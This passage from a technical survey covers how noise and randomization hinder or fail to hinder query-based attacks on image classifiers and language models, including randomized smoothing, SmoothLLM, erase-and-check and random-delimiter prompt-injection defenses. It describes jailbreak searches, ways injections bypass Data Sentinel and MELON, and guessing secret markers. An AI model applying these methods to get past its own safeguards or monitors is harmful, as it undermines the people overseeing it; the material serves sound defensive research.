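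Averaging repeated readings of an input works only if each reading uses a fresh random draw. If the draw is keyed to the input, repeats all give the same reading, so the attacker has to average over slightly different inputs instead. A draw that lasts for a whole session makes two inputs easier to compare than fresh draws do. If both inputs run with the same random system prompt, for example, anything it adds to both scores cancels out. However, the winning input may work only with that system prompt.

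### When a search can tolerate wrong comparisons

An attacker may not need to get every comparison right. Suppose that half of all changes raise the score by 0.01 and the other half lower it by 0.01. An attacker who takes one reading of each input accepts 56% of the good changes and 44% of the bad ones. Average progress per change tried is about a ninth of what it would be without noise, but each comparison takes 2 queries instead of 400. Per query, this search improves the input 24 times as fast as one that takes 200 readings of each input.

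The same careless attacker fails when good changes are rare. If only one change in ten is an improvement, the attacker accepts about seven bad changes for every good one, and the input gets worse over time. The search then makes progress only with more than 80 readings of each input. Noise therefore hinders attackers most when they try small changes blindly, and least when they already know roughly which direction to go.

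The attacker also has to measure the current best input again from time to time, because its recorded score is likely to be too high. Among 100 equally good inputs, the highest single reading will be about 0.125 too high on average. An input that is truly better by 0.01 then has only about a 1% chance of beating that reading the first time it is measured.

### Query counts on image classifiers

Researchers have measured these effects mostly on image classifiers. Byun, Go and Kim reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) that adding a little random noise to every image could "neutralize most query-based attacks" with little loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues considered this an overestimate in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), because an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes.

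In one analysis, the attacker tries to lower *f*(*x*), the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The image fools the classifier once *f* falls below zero. The attacker makes a change of size μ to the image and checks whether *f* went down, while the defender adds noise of size ν to both the original and the changed image. The protection depends on the ratio ν/μ. When both sizes were 0.01, an attack called NES almost never failed on small images. The attacker can weaken the protection by raising μ, but a larger μ also gives a less accurate estimate of how *f* responds to changes in the image. On larger images, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%.

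Qin and colleagues then tuned each attack's step size and number of repeated readings to suit the noise. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Failure rate without noise | With noise | Queries without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1% | 5% | 466 | 843 |
| Square | 2% | 12% | 137 | 762 |
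| SignHunter | 3% | 23% | 168 | 977 |
| Bandit | 3% | 48% | 210 | 273 |
| SimBA | 4% | 55% | 457 | 2,113 |

The noise lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 96.6% to 93.6%. It slowed some attacks far more than others. The query counts understate the delay because they exclude attacks that ran out of queries. For example, Bandit's query counts barely rose, but nearly half of its attacks failed.

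A further experiment tested averaging with and without a larger query limit. The noise was 20 times as large as the changes NES made, and without averaging, 48% of NES attacks failed within 10,000 queries. Averaging ten readings per comparison lowered this to 34% when the attacker also got ten times as many queries, but only to 44% within the original limit. On the larger images, averaging within the original limit made NES slightly less effective because it left too few queries for improving the image. Averaging helped Square more, since Square makes bigger changes, and its failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 12% within the original limit.

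*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer defenses. When the attacker averaged up to ten readings, the Square attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against random noise in the input, and 70% of the time against noise in the output or in the classifier's internal features. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defense, which multiplies the output scores by a random factor. When the factor was drawn from a wider range, the attacker had to average more readings.

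Changing only the reported scores can also preserve the classifier's answers to honest users. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that noise in the input can change those answers, while a defense that acts after the prediction can alter only the scores the attacker measures.

### An attack designed for wrong answers

HopSkipJump attacks classifiers that return only a label. It starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it toward the original picture, repeatedly halving the interval between them to find the point where the label changes. It then tests random changes around that point to find a promising direction and takes a step. A single wrong label during the halving can lead the search to the wrong point.

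Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, redesigned the attack to handle random answers. PopSkipJump estimates how noisy the labels are near the boundary, chooses the queries that will reveal most about where the boundary is, and calculates how many random changes it needs to find a good direction. They tested it on handwritten digits while replacing some of the classifier's labels with random wrong ones. Each cell gives the typical size of the change needed to fool the classifier and the number of queries. Smaller changes are better for the attacker.

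| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.60 (14,270) |
| 5% | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 0.63 (17,856) |
| 10% | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 0.65 (17,931) |

Replacing one label in twenty ruined the original attack, but the redesigned attack needed only 25% more queries. Sending every query three times used more queries than the redesigned attack and was less effective, because it repeated easy comparisons as often as hard ones.

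Heavier noise can require many more queries. If the classifier's yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability ε, the number of queries needed to find a direction grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². An error rate of 5% adds 23% to the number, 25% quadruples it, and 45% multiplies it by 100. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested several kinds of noise, including labels drawn with the temperature formula that language models use for tokens. They conclude that such defenses offer "almost no extra robustness", but also report that high noise can require orders of magnitude more queries. Qin and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it ran out of queries, whereas PopSkipJump used as many as it needed, so the same defense can do well by the first standard and poorly by the second.

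### Optimizing the average over the defense's randomness

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the score. A random defense makes the gradient random too. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by looking for an input that works on average. If the defense applies a random transformation *t* to the input *x*, the attacker optimizes

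the average of f(t(x)) over all t

instead of *f*(*t*(*x*)) for any particular *t*. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore draw several transformations, calculate a gradient for each, average them and take one step.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation (EOT) against defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference. One defense switched off random parts of the network. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. Another enlarged each image by a small random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. Its designers had tried an attack on a handful of fixed combinations of size and position, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible.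 EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier all ten times it was tested.

The resizing defense had about 12,500 combinations of size and position, or nearly 14 bits of entropy. Athalye and colleagues used a single image that worked for practically all of them, so they did not need the thousands of tries it would have taken to guess the right one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded more generally that adding randomness rarely helps a defense that does not rely on it in a principled way.

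Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most of these attacks had not needed averaging. They took five random defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them again with one gradient per step. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. For the resizing defense, 200 gradients were enough, compared with 30,000 in the earlier evaluation. With many small steps, the errors in successive gradients largely cancel out, as in the search that accepts wrong comparisons. Averaging helped only against heavier noise. In one such test, 100 steps with ten gradients each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one gradient each.

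Gao and colleagues also questioned whether the noise makes a classifier more robust at all. Their theoretical example has two equally common classes of numbers, centered on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign of the number, the attacker can shift it by a limited amount, and the defense adds random noise with an average of 1. With a maximum shift of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, their formulas give these results:

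| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, after retraining | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, after retraining, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Adding noise improves the usual measure of robustness, shown in the last column, even though the classifier gets fewer answers right under attack than it did without noise. This happens because the noisy classifier already gets many of the vulnerable cases wrong without an attack, and the measure excludes those cases. Retraining the classifier to ignore the noise restores some accuracy but removes some of the apparent protection.

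Qin and colleagues, by contrast, got stronger protection after training their classifier on noisy images. The training let them increase the noise from 0.02 to 0.05, whereas Gao and colleagues compared classifiers at the same noise level. The training alone also helped. NES failed 41% of the time against the retrained classifier without noise and 52% of the time with noise.

The two groups agree that noise hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries. Athalye and colleagues reject query limits as a measure of security, arguing that a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their argument is reasonable when the attacker owns a copy of the model, but less so when the attacker must send every query to a service that can count them.

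### Scores from a language model

Token probabilities make it easy for an attacker to search for inputs that get past a language model's refusals. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) appended 25 tokens to a harmful request, changed a few of them at random, and kept the change if it raised the probability that the answer would start with a word such as "Sure". They allowed up to 10,000 changes per run. Combined with a handwritten prompt, the search succeeded on all 50 test requests for GPT-4o and several open models, as scored by a judge model.

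The reported probabilities for OpenAI's models varied between identical queries, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this variation made their search less effective, though it still largely succeeded. The attack in *PAL* (2024) worked out a token's probability by comparing two queries, which requires all other scores to stay the same between them. The attack's checks caught between 1 and 10 unwanted changes per run, too few to affect the results noticeably. Accidental variation of this size is a weak defense. OpenAI stopped such attacks more effectively by changing the interface so that the adjustment they relied on no longer affected the reported probabilities.

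Without token probabilities, the attacker has to estimate success rates from sampled answers. Each answer is only a success or a failure, so it is a very noisy measure of the rate. Telling an input that works 30% of the time from one that works 50% of the time takes 46 answers from each, but telling 1% from 2% takes about 1,180, again for a gap of two standard deviations. After 1,180 answers, the attacker can expect about 12 successes from the worse input alone, so someone who wants a single harmful answer has no reason to finish the comparison. An attacker who plants text for other people's agents does have a reason, because doubling the success rate doubles the number of victims.

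*Decision Hijacking* (2026) shows how much a reported probability helps an attacker. The attack targets Jev, a system that returns a probability for each action an agent could choose. The attacker searches 72 combinations of fixed text fragments for the one that makes a target action most likely. The average probability of the target action rose from 4.3% to 8.4%, with most of the gain in the first eight queries. An attacker who saw only which action the agent chose would need about 280 answers from each of two inputs to detect a difference of that size. Even with exact scores, the researchers counted a case as a success only if the agent chose the target action at least three times out of five.

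Attackers who can't get scores from a chat service may still get them from another service. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used Google's fine-tuning service, which lets developers train a Gemini model on their own examples and reports a number related to how well the model predicts each one. They used these numbers to guide a search for prompt injections, and the resulting injections succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on Gemini models. Noise in the chat service would not have disturbed this search.

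The judge model that scores the answers can also add noise, so Monteuuis and colleagues examined its settings both during the search for a jailbreak and in the final evaluation.

Making feedback noisier may also do little to hinder an attacker, because feedback within a conversation may be of little use to begin with. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker model had ten turns to get past both a monitor and the target model's safeguards, and learned after each turn which of the two it had defeated. In early experiments, this worked no better than repeating the first turn ten times independently. The researchers then used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its success on a single turn from 20% to 26%.

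### Stronger searches and hidden values

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language model defenses with searches tailored to each. The attacks repeat four steps: propose inputs, score them, select the best and update the method for proposing new ones. Their success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

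None of the 12 defenses works mainly by adding noise, so the results do not measure how much noise would slow these searches. The closest cases are two defenses that depend on a value the attacker is not supposed to know, and in both, the search found inputs that made that value irrelevant. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and raises an alarm if the model does not repeat it. The attackers trained a model to write text that left the key intact but redefined the task, and this text bypassed the defense in every case. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden, harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from planted instructions. A search with no knowledge of this defense succeeded 76% of the time, by finding text that happened to work only in the first run. With full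 knowledge of the design, the search succeeded 95% of the time.

These searches also make large changes at each step, because a language model or a person rewrites the whole text. One version can therefore be far better than the last, and the attacker needs few measurements to notice. More than 500 people competed to defeat some of the same defenses, trying one input at a time with limited feedback. On a selected subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every task.

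## Randomized smoothing and what its guarantees cover

Defenders can average over noise, just as attackers can. Randomized smoothing combines many noisy predictions into one answer, which makes it possible to prove that small changes to the input won't change that answer. In 2019 it was the only defense with such a proof that worked on ImageNet, a standard set of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories.

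### A vote over noisy copies of an image

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any image classifier *f* into a smoothed classifier *g*:

1. Make many copies of the image and add separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy with *f*.
3. Return the most common label.

Let *p*_A be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the most common label, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The label that *g* returns then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

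R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This distance is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. Within 0.64, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each.

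The proof asks how bad *f* could possibly be. Suppose there are only two labels, and *f* gives the right one to 90% of noisy copies. The attacker shifts the image, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The two clouds overlap, so *f* must still be right on much of the new one. In the worst case, the 10% of copies that *f* gets wrong all lie on the side toward which the attacker is moving. The share of correct copies after a shift of length *d* is then

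Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns standard deviations back into a probability. With σ = 0.5, the share falls from 90% to 75% at a distance of 0.3 and to 50% at 0.64, where the vote is tied. No other arrangement of errors could lower it faster.

The proof covers the worst case, so it holds for any classifier, however large or poorly understood. *R* can't be increased without knowing more about *f*, because any change larger than *R* would fool some classifier with the same two probabilities. The noise determines the shape of the protected region. Symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only a ball around the image, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other shapes.

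### Sampling and lost accuracy

The defender can't average over all possible noise, so it has to estimate *p*_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies to see which label was ahead, then another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on *p*_A with 99.9% confidence. A small sample can certify only a small radius, even when every copy gets the same label. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is at most 0.75 for 100 copies and about 1.9 for 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

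Predicting a label without computing its radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The algorithm declines to answer if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause this with a change within the radius that brings the vote close to a tie, so the guarantee rules out a wrong label but does not ensure that the algorithm will answer.

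The noise also makes photographs harder to recognize. For each radius, the table shows the noise level that certified the most photographs.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Correct without attack | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Why the noise need not be secret

The theorem applies to *g*, which is not random, because *f* and the image determine which label *f* would give most often over all possible noise. An attacker who knows the network and the noise level, and has unlimited computing power, still can't find a change within the radius that alters this label. Expectation over transformation defeats many random defenses by optimizing the average, but it fails within the radius because the average favors the same label throughout. Address randomization, by contrast,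 stops protecting a program once the attacker learns the layout.

Unpredictability matters only because a real system votes over a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues set the chance that a prediction differs from *g* to at most 0.1%. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times could therefore have up to a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. If the noise is fixed, resubmitting the image doesn't help, but an attacker who knows the noise can look for an image that the system mislabels under that noise. Using more copies reduces both risks. Lucas and colleagues found that about five copies were enough to make fixed noise as robust as fresh noise against an attack tailored to the defense.

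### SmoothLLM and a vote over 11 copies

Text has no pixels to shift slightly, and a written answer is not a label. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, deal with the first problem by changing characters and with the second by voting only on whether the answer is harmful:

1. Make *N* copies of the request and replace a share *q* of the characters in each with random ones.
2. Send every copy to the model.
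3. Have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the others.

Other versions insert extra characters or overwrite a continuous block.

Suppose there are 11 copies, so an attempt succeeds if the attack works on at least six. If it works on each copy with probability *r*, the probability of success is

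Σₜ C(11, t) rᵗ (1 − r)^(11 − t), for t from 6 to 11

The last column of the table assumes that the attacker sends the same request 100 times and that the defense draws new copies each time.

| Chance that the attack works on one copy | One attempt | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 30% | 7.8% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 75% | almost 100% |

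Without the vote, an attack that works 10% of the time would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts, so the vote is a strong defense against it. But if an attack works 60% of the time, the vote raises its chance of success on a single attempt to 75%. The attacker therefore needs an input that works under most random changes, and one lucky success is much less useful than it would be without the vote. This should hinder the Best-of-N attack in particular, because the variations that had worked once for Hughes and colleagues worked again less than half the time at temperature 1.

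The operator could also compute the random changes from the request and a secret key, so that the same text always produces the same copies. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per copy would then have a 0.03% chance overall, however many times they sent that text, although rewording it would still produce new copies.

### The assumption behind SmoothLLM's guarantee

To calculate how often the defense works, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack is a harmful request followed by a string of characters, as in the GCG attack. They call the string *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change, and works otherwise. The chance that a copy defeats the attack is the chance that at least *k* of the random replacements land in the string, which can be calculated by counting the possible placements.

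For attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the adversarial string. Suppose an attack fails when at least *k* = 8 characters of that string change. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the prompt's characters, or 16, at least eight characters of the string change in about 78% of copies, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99% of the time. If it replaces 5%, or eight characters, all eight replacements must fall in the string and differ from the originals. That happens in fewer than 1% of copies, so the vote almost never stops the attack. The guarantee thus depends heavily on *k*, a property of the attack that the operator can't observe in advance.

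Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that real attacks do not stop working at a sharp threshold. When they changed *i* characters in GCG strings aimed at Llama 2, the success rate followed

0.292 e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013

It dropped quickly at first, to 4% after six changes, but leveled off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, under which an attack may still work with probability up to ε after *k* or more changes. An operator measures ε on known attacks and works out how many copies to use. In their example, with *k* = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are enough to stop at least 95% of attacks.

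However, an average success rate doesn't show how well a particular attack will work. A rate of 5% could mean that every attack works on 5% of its copies, so a vote over ten copies stops practically all of them. It could also mean that 5% of the attacks work on every copy, so the vote stops none of that 5%. An attacker will look for attacks of the second kind. The certificate also covers only attacks that resemble the measured ones. Character changes weakened PAIR much less than GCG because PAIR's rewritten requests depend on their meaning rather than on an exact string.

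### How well SmoothLLM worked

Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and on about half of those to Llama 2. With random replacements and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies lowered the rates to 14% and 3%, because the attack must work on both to succeed on a majority.

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM halved the number of successful PAIR attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) later measured a much smaller effect on GPT-3.5, where SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate from 92% to 60%. All four SmoothLLM authors also co-wrote this later paper, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*.

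Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM indirectly, because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM's character changes are not differentiable. They attacked a similar defense that smooths over tokens, then tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. These strings did no better than ordinary GCG strings, but a search that queries SmoothLLM itself and keeps the strings that survive the vote might still do better.

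Changing characters also makes ordinary questions harder to answer. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of characters and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 77% to 70%. With many more changes, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some automatic judges classify that reply as a jailbreak.

### Rewriting requests and adding noise to embeddings

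Ji and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each copy of the request instead of changing characters at random. The model corrects the spelling, changes the tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats the request, and the defense votes on the answers as before. A small trained network chooses which of the seven operations to apply. It learned to summarize or reformat suspicious requests, which can remove a fictional framing, and to make only light changes to harmless ones.

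On Vicuna, this lowered the success rate of ready-made GCG attacks from 100% to 2% and of PAIR attacks from 100% to 20%. The model's score for following instructions fell only from 47% to 44%, while SmoothLLM with random replacements cut it to 19%. The network had trained on other examples of the same two attacks, which probably helped. When Ji and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended model, so that the attack could adapt to its answers, it succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% without a defense.

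This method has no certificate, and a rewritten copy can preserve an attack. Ji and colleagues examined 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna had paraphrased. The meaningless string disappeared from only 17 of them. In the other 83, Vicuna had turned it into a readable instruction, such as a demand for computer code or a particular tone.

In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) add noise inside the model, to the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token. The defense makes ten noisy versions of the embeddings of the user's message. The model predicts the next token from each version, and the most common prediction is appended to all ten. After 20 tokens, the voting stops and the model finishes the answer from the original message, on the assumption that an answer that starts as a refusal usually stays a refusal.

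At a moderate noise level, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 94% to 9%, and the model's score in a comparison of answer quality fell from 61.5% to 57.7%. Noise reduced PAIR's success less, from 84% to 50% at a low level and to 30% at a higher one, where the quality score fell to 50.3%. All the attack prompts were written in advance for the undefended model, so the experiment did not test what an attacker who knew about the noise could do.

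Adding Gaussian noise to embeddings looks similar to the original method, but Hase and colleagues offer no certificate. A theorem about small shifts would be of limited use here because the attacker replaces whole tokens, which can move an embedding a long way, or adds tokens that have no counterpart in the original message.

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines both kinds of change. The defense randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the request, then rewrites the copy into normal text. The model answers the rewritten copies, and the defense refuses unless more than half of the answers comply. The random changes are meant to break the attack, and the rewriting is meant to keep the request understandable to the model.

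The guarantee concerns the vote. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one repaired copy of a harmful request. The vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For a 95% chance of refusal with ten copies, the theorem requires α to be at least 89%, although an exact calculation shows that 70% is enough. Both calculations assume that the model already refuses most copies, which the theorem can't establish for an attack nobody has seen. Lin and colleagues also derive how much the defense must damage each copy, assuming that refusals increase at least in proportion to the damage. They don't prove this assumption for any model.

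They also ran PAIR directly against several defenses. The next table shows how often PAIR succeeded and how often Vicuna correctly followed harmless instructions under each defense. Semantic smoothing and Disrupt-and-Rectify both use a trained network to choose the rewriting operation.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed (Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% | 38% |
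| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% | 20% |
| Semantic smoothing | 28% | 4% | 16% | 22% | 35% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 37% |
| Erase-and-check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify has the best balance of the five rows, but PAIR is a weaker test than searches tailored to a single defense, like those of Nasr and colleagues. AutoDAN-Turbo, a ready-made attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded against Disrupt-and-Rectify on 38% of requests for Vicuna and Qwen2.5. The four models are also old, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

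### A guarantee without noise

Erase-and-check, the last row of the table, gets its guarantee from exhaustive search. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole request, then on the request without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure blocks the request.

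If an attacker appends up to *d* tokens to disguise a harmful request that the filter recognizes, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the filter checks it and flags it. This holds regardless of which tokens the attacker chose, how long the search took or how much the attacker knows. Testing the filter on plain harmful requests is therefore enough to certify the defense. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of them, and a small classifier trained for the purpose caught all 120 in its test set. The classifier is deterministic, so repeating a request that it blocks never helps. Llama 2's verdicts vary, and its 92% is an average over many samples.

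The guarantee fails if the attacker rewords the request, because erasing tokens can't then restore the original. The method also needs far more checks if the extra tokens can be anywhere. For a 100-token request, erasing up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks if the attacker can only add tokens to the end, and roughly 2,000 if the attacker can insert one block at any point. If the extra tokens can be scattered, erasing up to just three takes more than 166,000 checks.

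Each additional check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless request. Kumar and colleagues report that the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of safe prompts when erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, but they generated those prompts with ChatGPT. On the instruction test in the table, erase-and-check halved Vicuna's score.

Checking only a random sample of the shortened versions saves time. When it checked 30% of them, the small classifier still caught over 90% of GCG attacks that added up to 20 tokens. But this sampling method has no certificate, and if the sample is redrawn for each request, an attacker can resend the same text until the sample misses every version the classifier would flag.

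### Why no radius covers rewording

A certified radius requires a way to measure the distance between two inputs, and noise that makes nearby inputs look alike to a known degree. For Gaussian noise, the overlap between the noisy versions of two images depends only on the distance between the original images. For random character changes, the distance can be the number of characters that differ.

Randomized smoothing's guarantees do not extend to rewording. The number of changed words is a poor measure of the change in meaning, because two requests can mean the same thing and share almost no words, while a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A language model could supply the noise by paraphrasing requests, but a guarantee would require proof of how often it turns two equivalent requests into the same text. The proof would have to cover every pair an attacker might write, and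 nobody can calculate this for a large neural network.

Proofs are possible when the permitted changes are known in advance. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that certifies text classifiers against swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. A jailbreak isn't limited to such a list, and PAIR may wrap a request in a story several sentences long. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave changes of meaning to future work. Against rewording in general, smoothing therefore offers measured success rates rather than proofs, and those rates apply to the attacks tested.

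### The cost in model calls

SmoothLLM with ten copies makes ten model calls and ten judgments per request. Semantic smoothing also rewrites each copy, so ten copies take 20 calls before judging. Disrupt-and-Rectify took 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single copy. Two copies were nearly as effective against GCG as ten, but with two, a harmless request is refused if the model refuses either copy. Embedding smoothing needs less computation for long answers because it votes only on the first 20 tokens. A 500-token answer takes 680 token computations instead of 500, and the model must process the request 11 times.

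GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while the defense by Robey and colleagues makes at most about 20 calls to answer a request. They argue that the attacker therefore has to do most of the computation. However, an attacker can reuse a string on other requests and even on other models, whereas the operator has to make the extra calls for every request, including harmless ones.

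## Random system prompts and delimiters

Randomized smoothing changes the user's text, but an operator can also randomize its own part of the input. It can enclose untrusted text in a secret random marker, which an attacker has to guess if the injected instruction needs to close the marker. Or it can vary the wording of its safety instructions, in which case there is no single value to guess.

### Marking untrusted text

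*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) tests three ways of showing a model which text it should not obey. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words. Encoding converts the text into a format such as base64, which capable models can read directly. In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text.

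The evaluation used 1,000 documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5, the attack worked about 60% of the time without a defense. Delimiters halved that rate, datamarking lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero.

Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who knows the delimiter can write it into a document and add instructions that seem to come from the operator. They recommend assuming that the whole system prompt has leaked and generating a new delimiter for each call. If the delimiter has *k* characters from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*ᵏ. For five characters from the 32 punctuation marks on a keyboard, that is about one in 34 million.

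### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, turned this idea into a defense called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. For every request, it takes four steps:

1. Pick a pair of markers at random from a list.
2. Put the user's input between them.
3. Pick a system prompt template at random and insert the same pair, so that the model knows where the input begins and ends.
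4. Send the template and the enclosed input to the model.

To build the list, the researchers designed 100 pairs of markers, tested them against strong attacks and kept 20 that failed less than 20% of the time. A language model then generated variations, and further testing left 84 pairs that failed at most 10% of the time. The best pairs had at least ten characters and contained words such as "BEGIN". No emoji pair had a failure rate below 10%. Since a marker's appearance affects how well it works, it must act as a signal to the model as well as a secret.

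In the main test, an agent that summarizes text received 1,200 ready-made attacks, five times each. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Llama, attacks that used special characters to confuse the structure of the prompt had a 0.4% success rate, while those that asked the model to play a role had a 33% success rate. The researchers did not run the same attacks against an agent with one fixed marker, so the test doesn't show how much the randomness affected these rates.

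### How much a larger secret helps

Wang and colleagues also calculated the success rate of an attacker who knows the list and guesses one pair per attempt. Let *n* be the number of pairs and *b* the average success rate of attacks with a wrong guess. If a right guess always works, the per-attempt success rate is

p = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) b

Only 1/*n* depends on the size of the secret. As *n* grows, *p* approaches *b* but never falls below it. The table applies the formula with *b* = 5%.

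| Marker | Entropy | Chance of a right guess | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 pairs | 3.3 bits | 10% | 14.5% |
| One of 100 pairs | 6.6 bits | 1% | 6.0% |
| 5 random punctuation marks | 25 bits | 1 in 34 million | 5.0% |
| 16 random hexadecimal characters | 64 bits | 1 in 18 quintillion | 5.0% |

Replacing the pool of 100 pairs with a 64-bit marker lowers the success rate per attempt by about one percentage point. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time against the pool and 99.4% against the marker.

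The formula may overstate how well small pools protect, because it allows only one guess per attempt. An attacker who has the list could put all 84 closing markers into a single document of about a page. Whether a model would then obey the text after the matching marker is untested. A marker with 64 random bits has too many possible values to list this way.

### A new marker for every request

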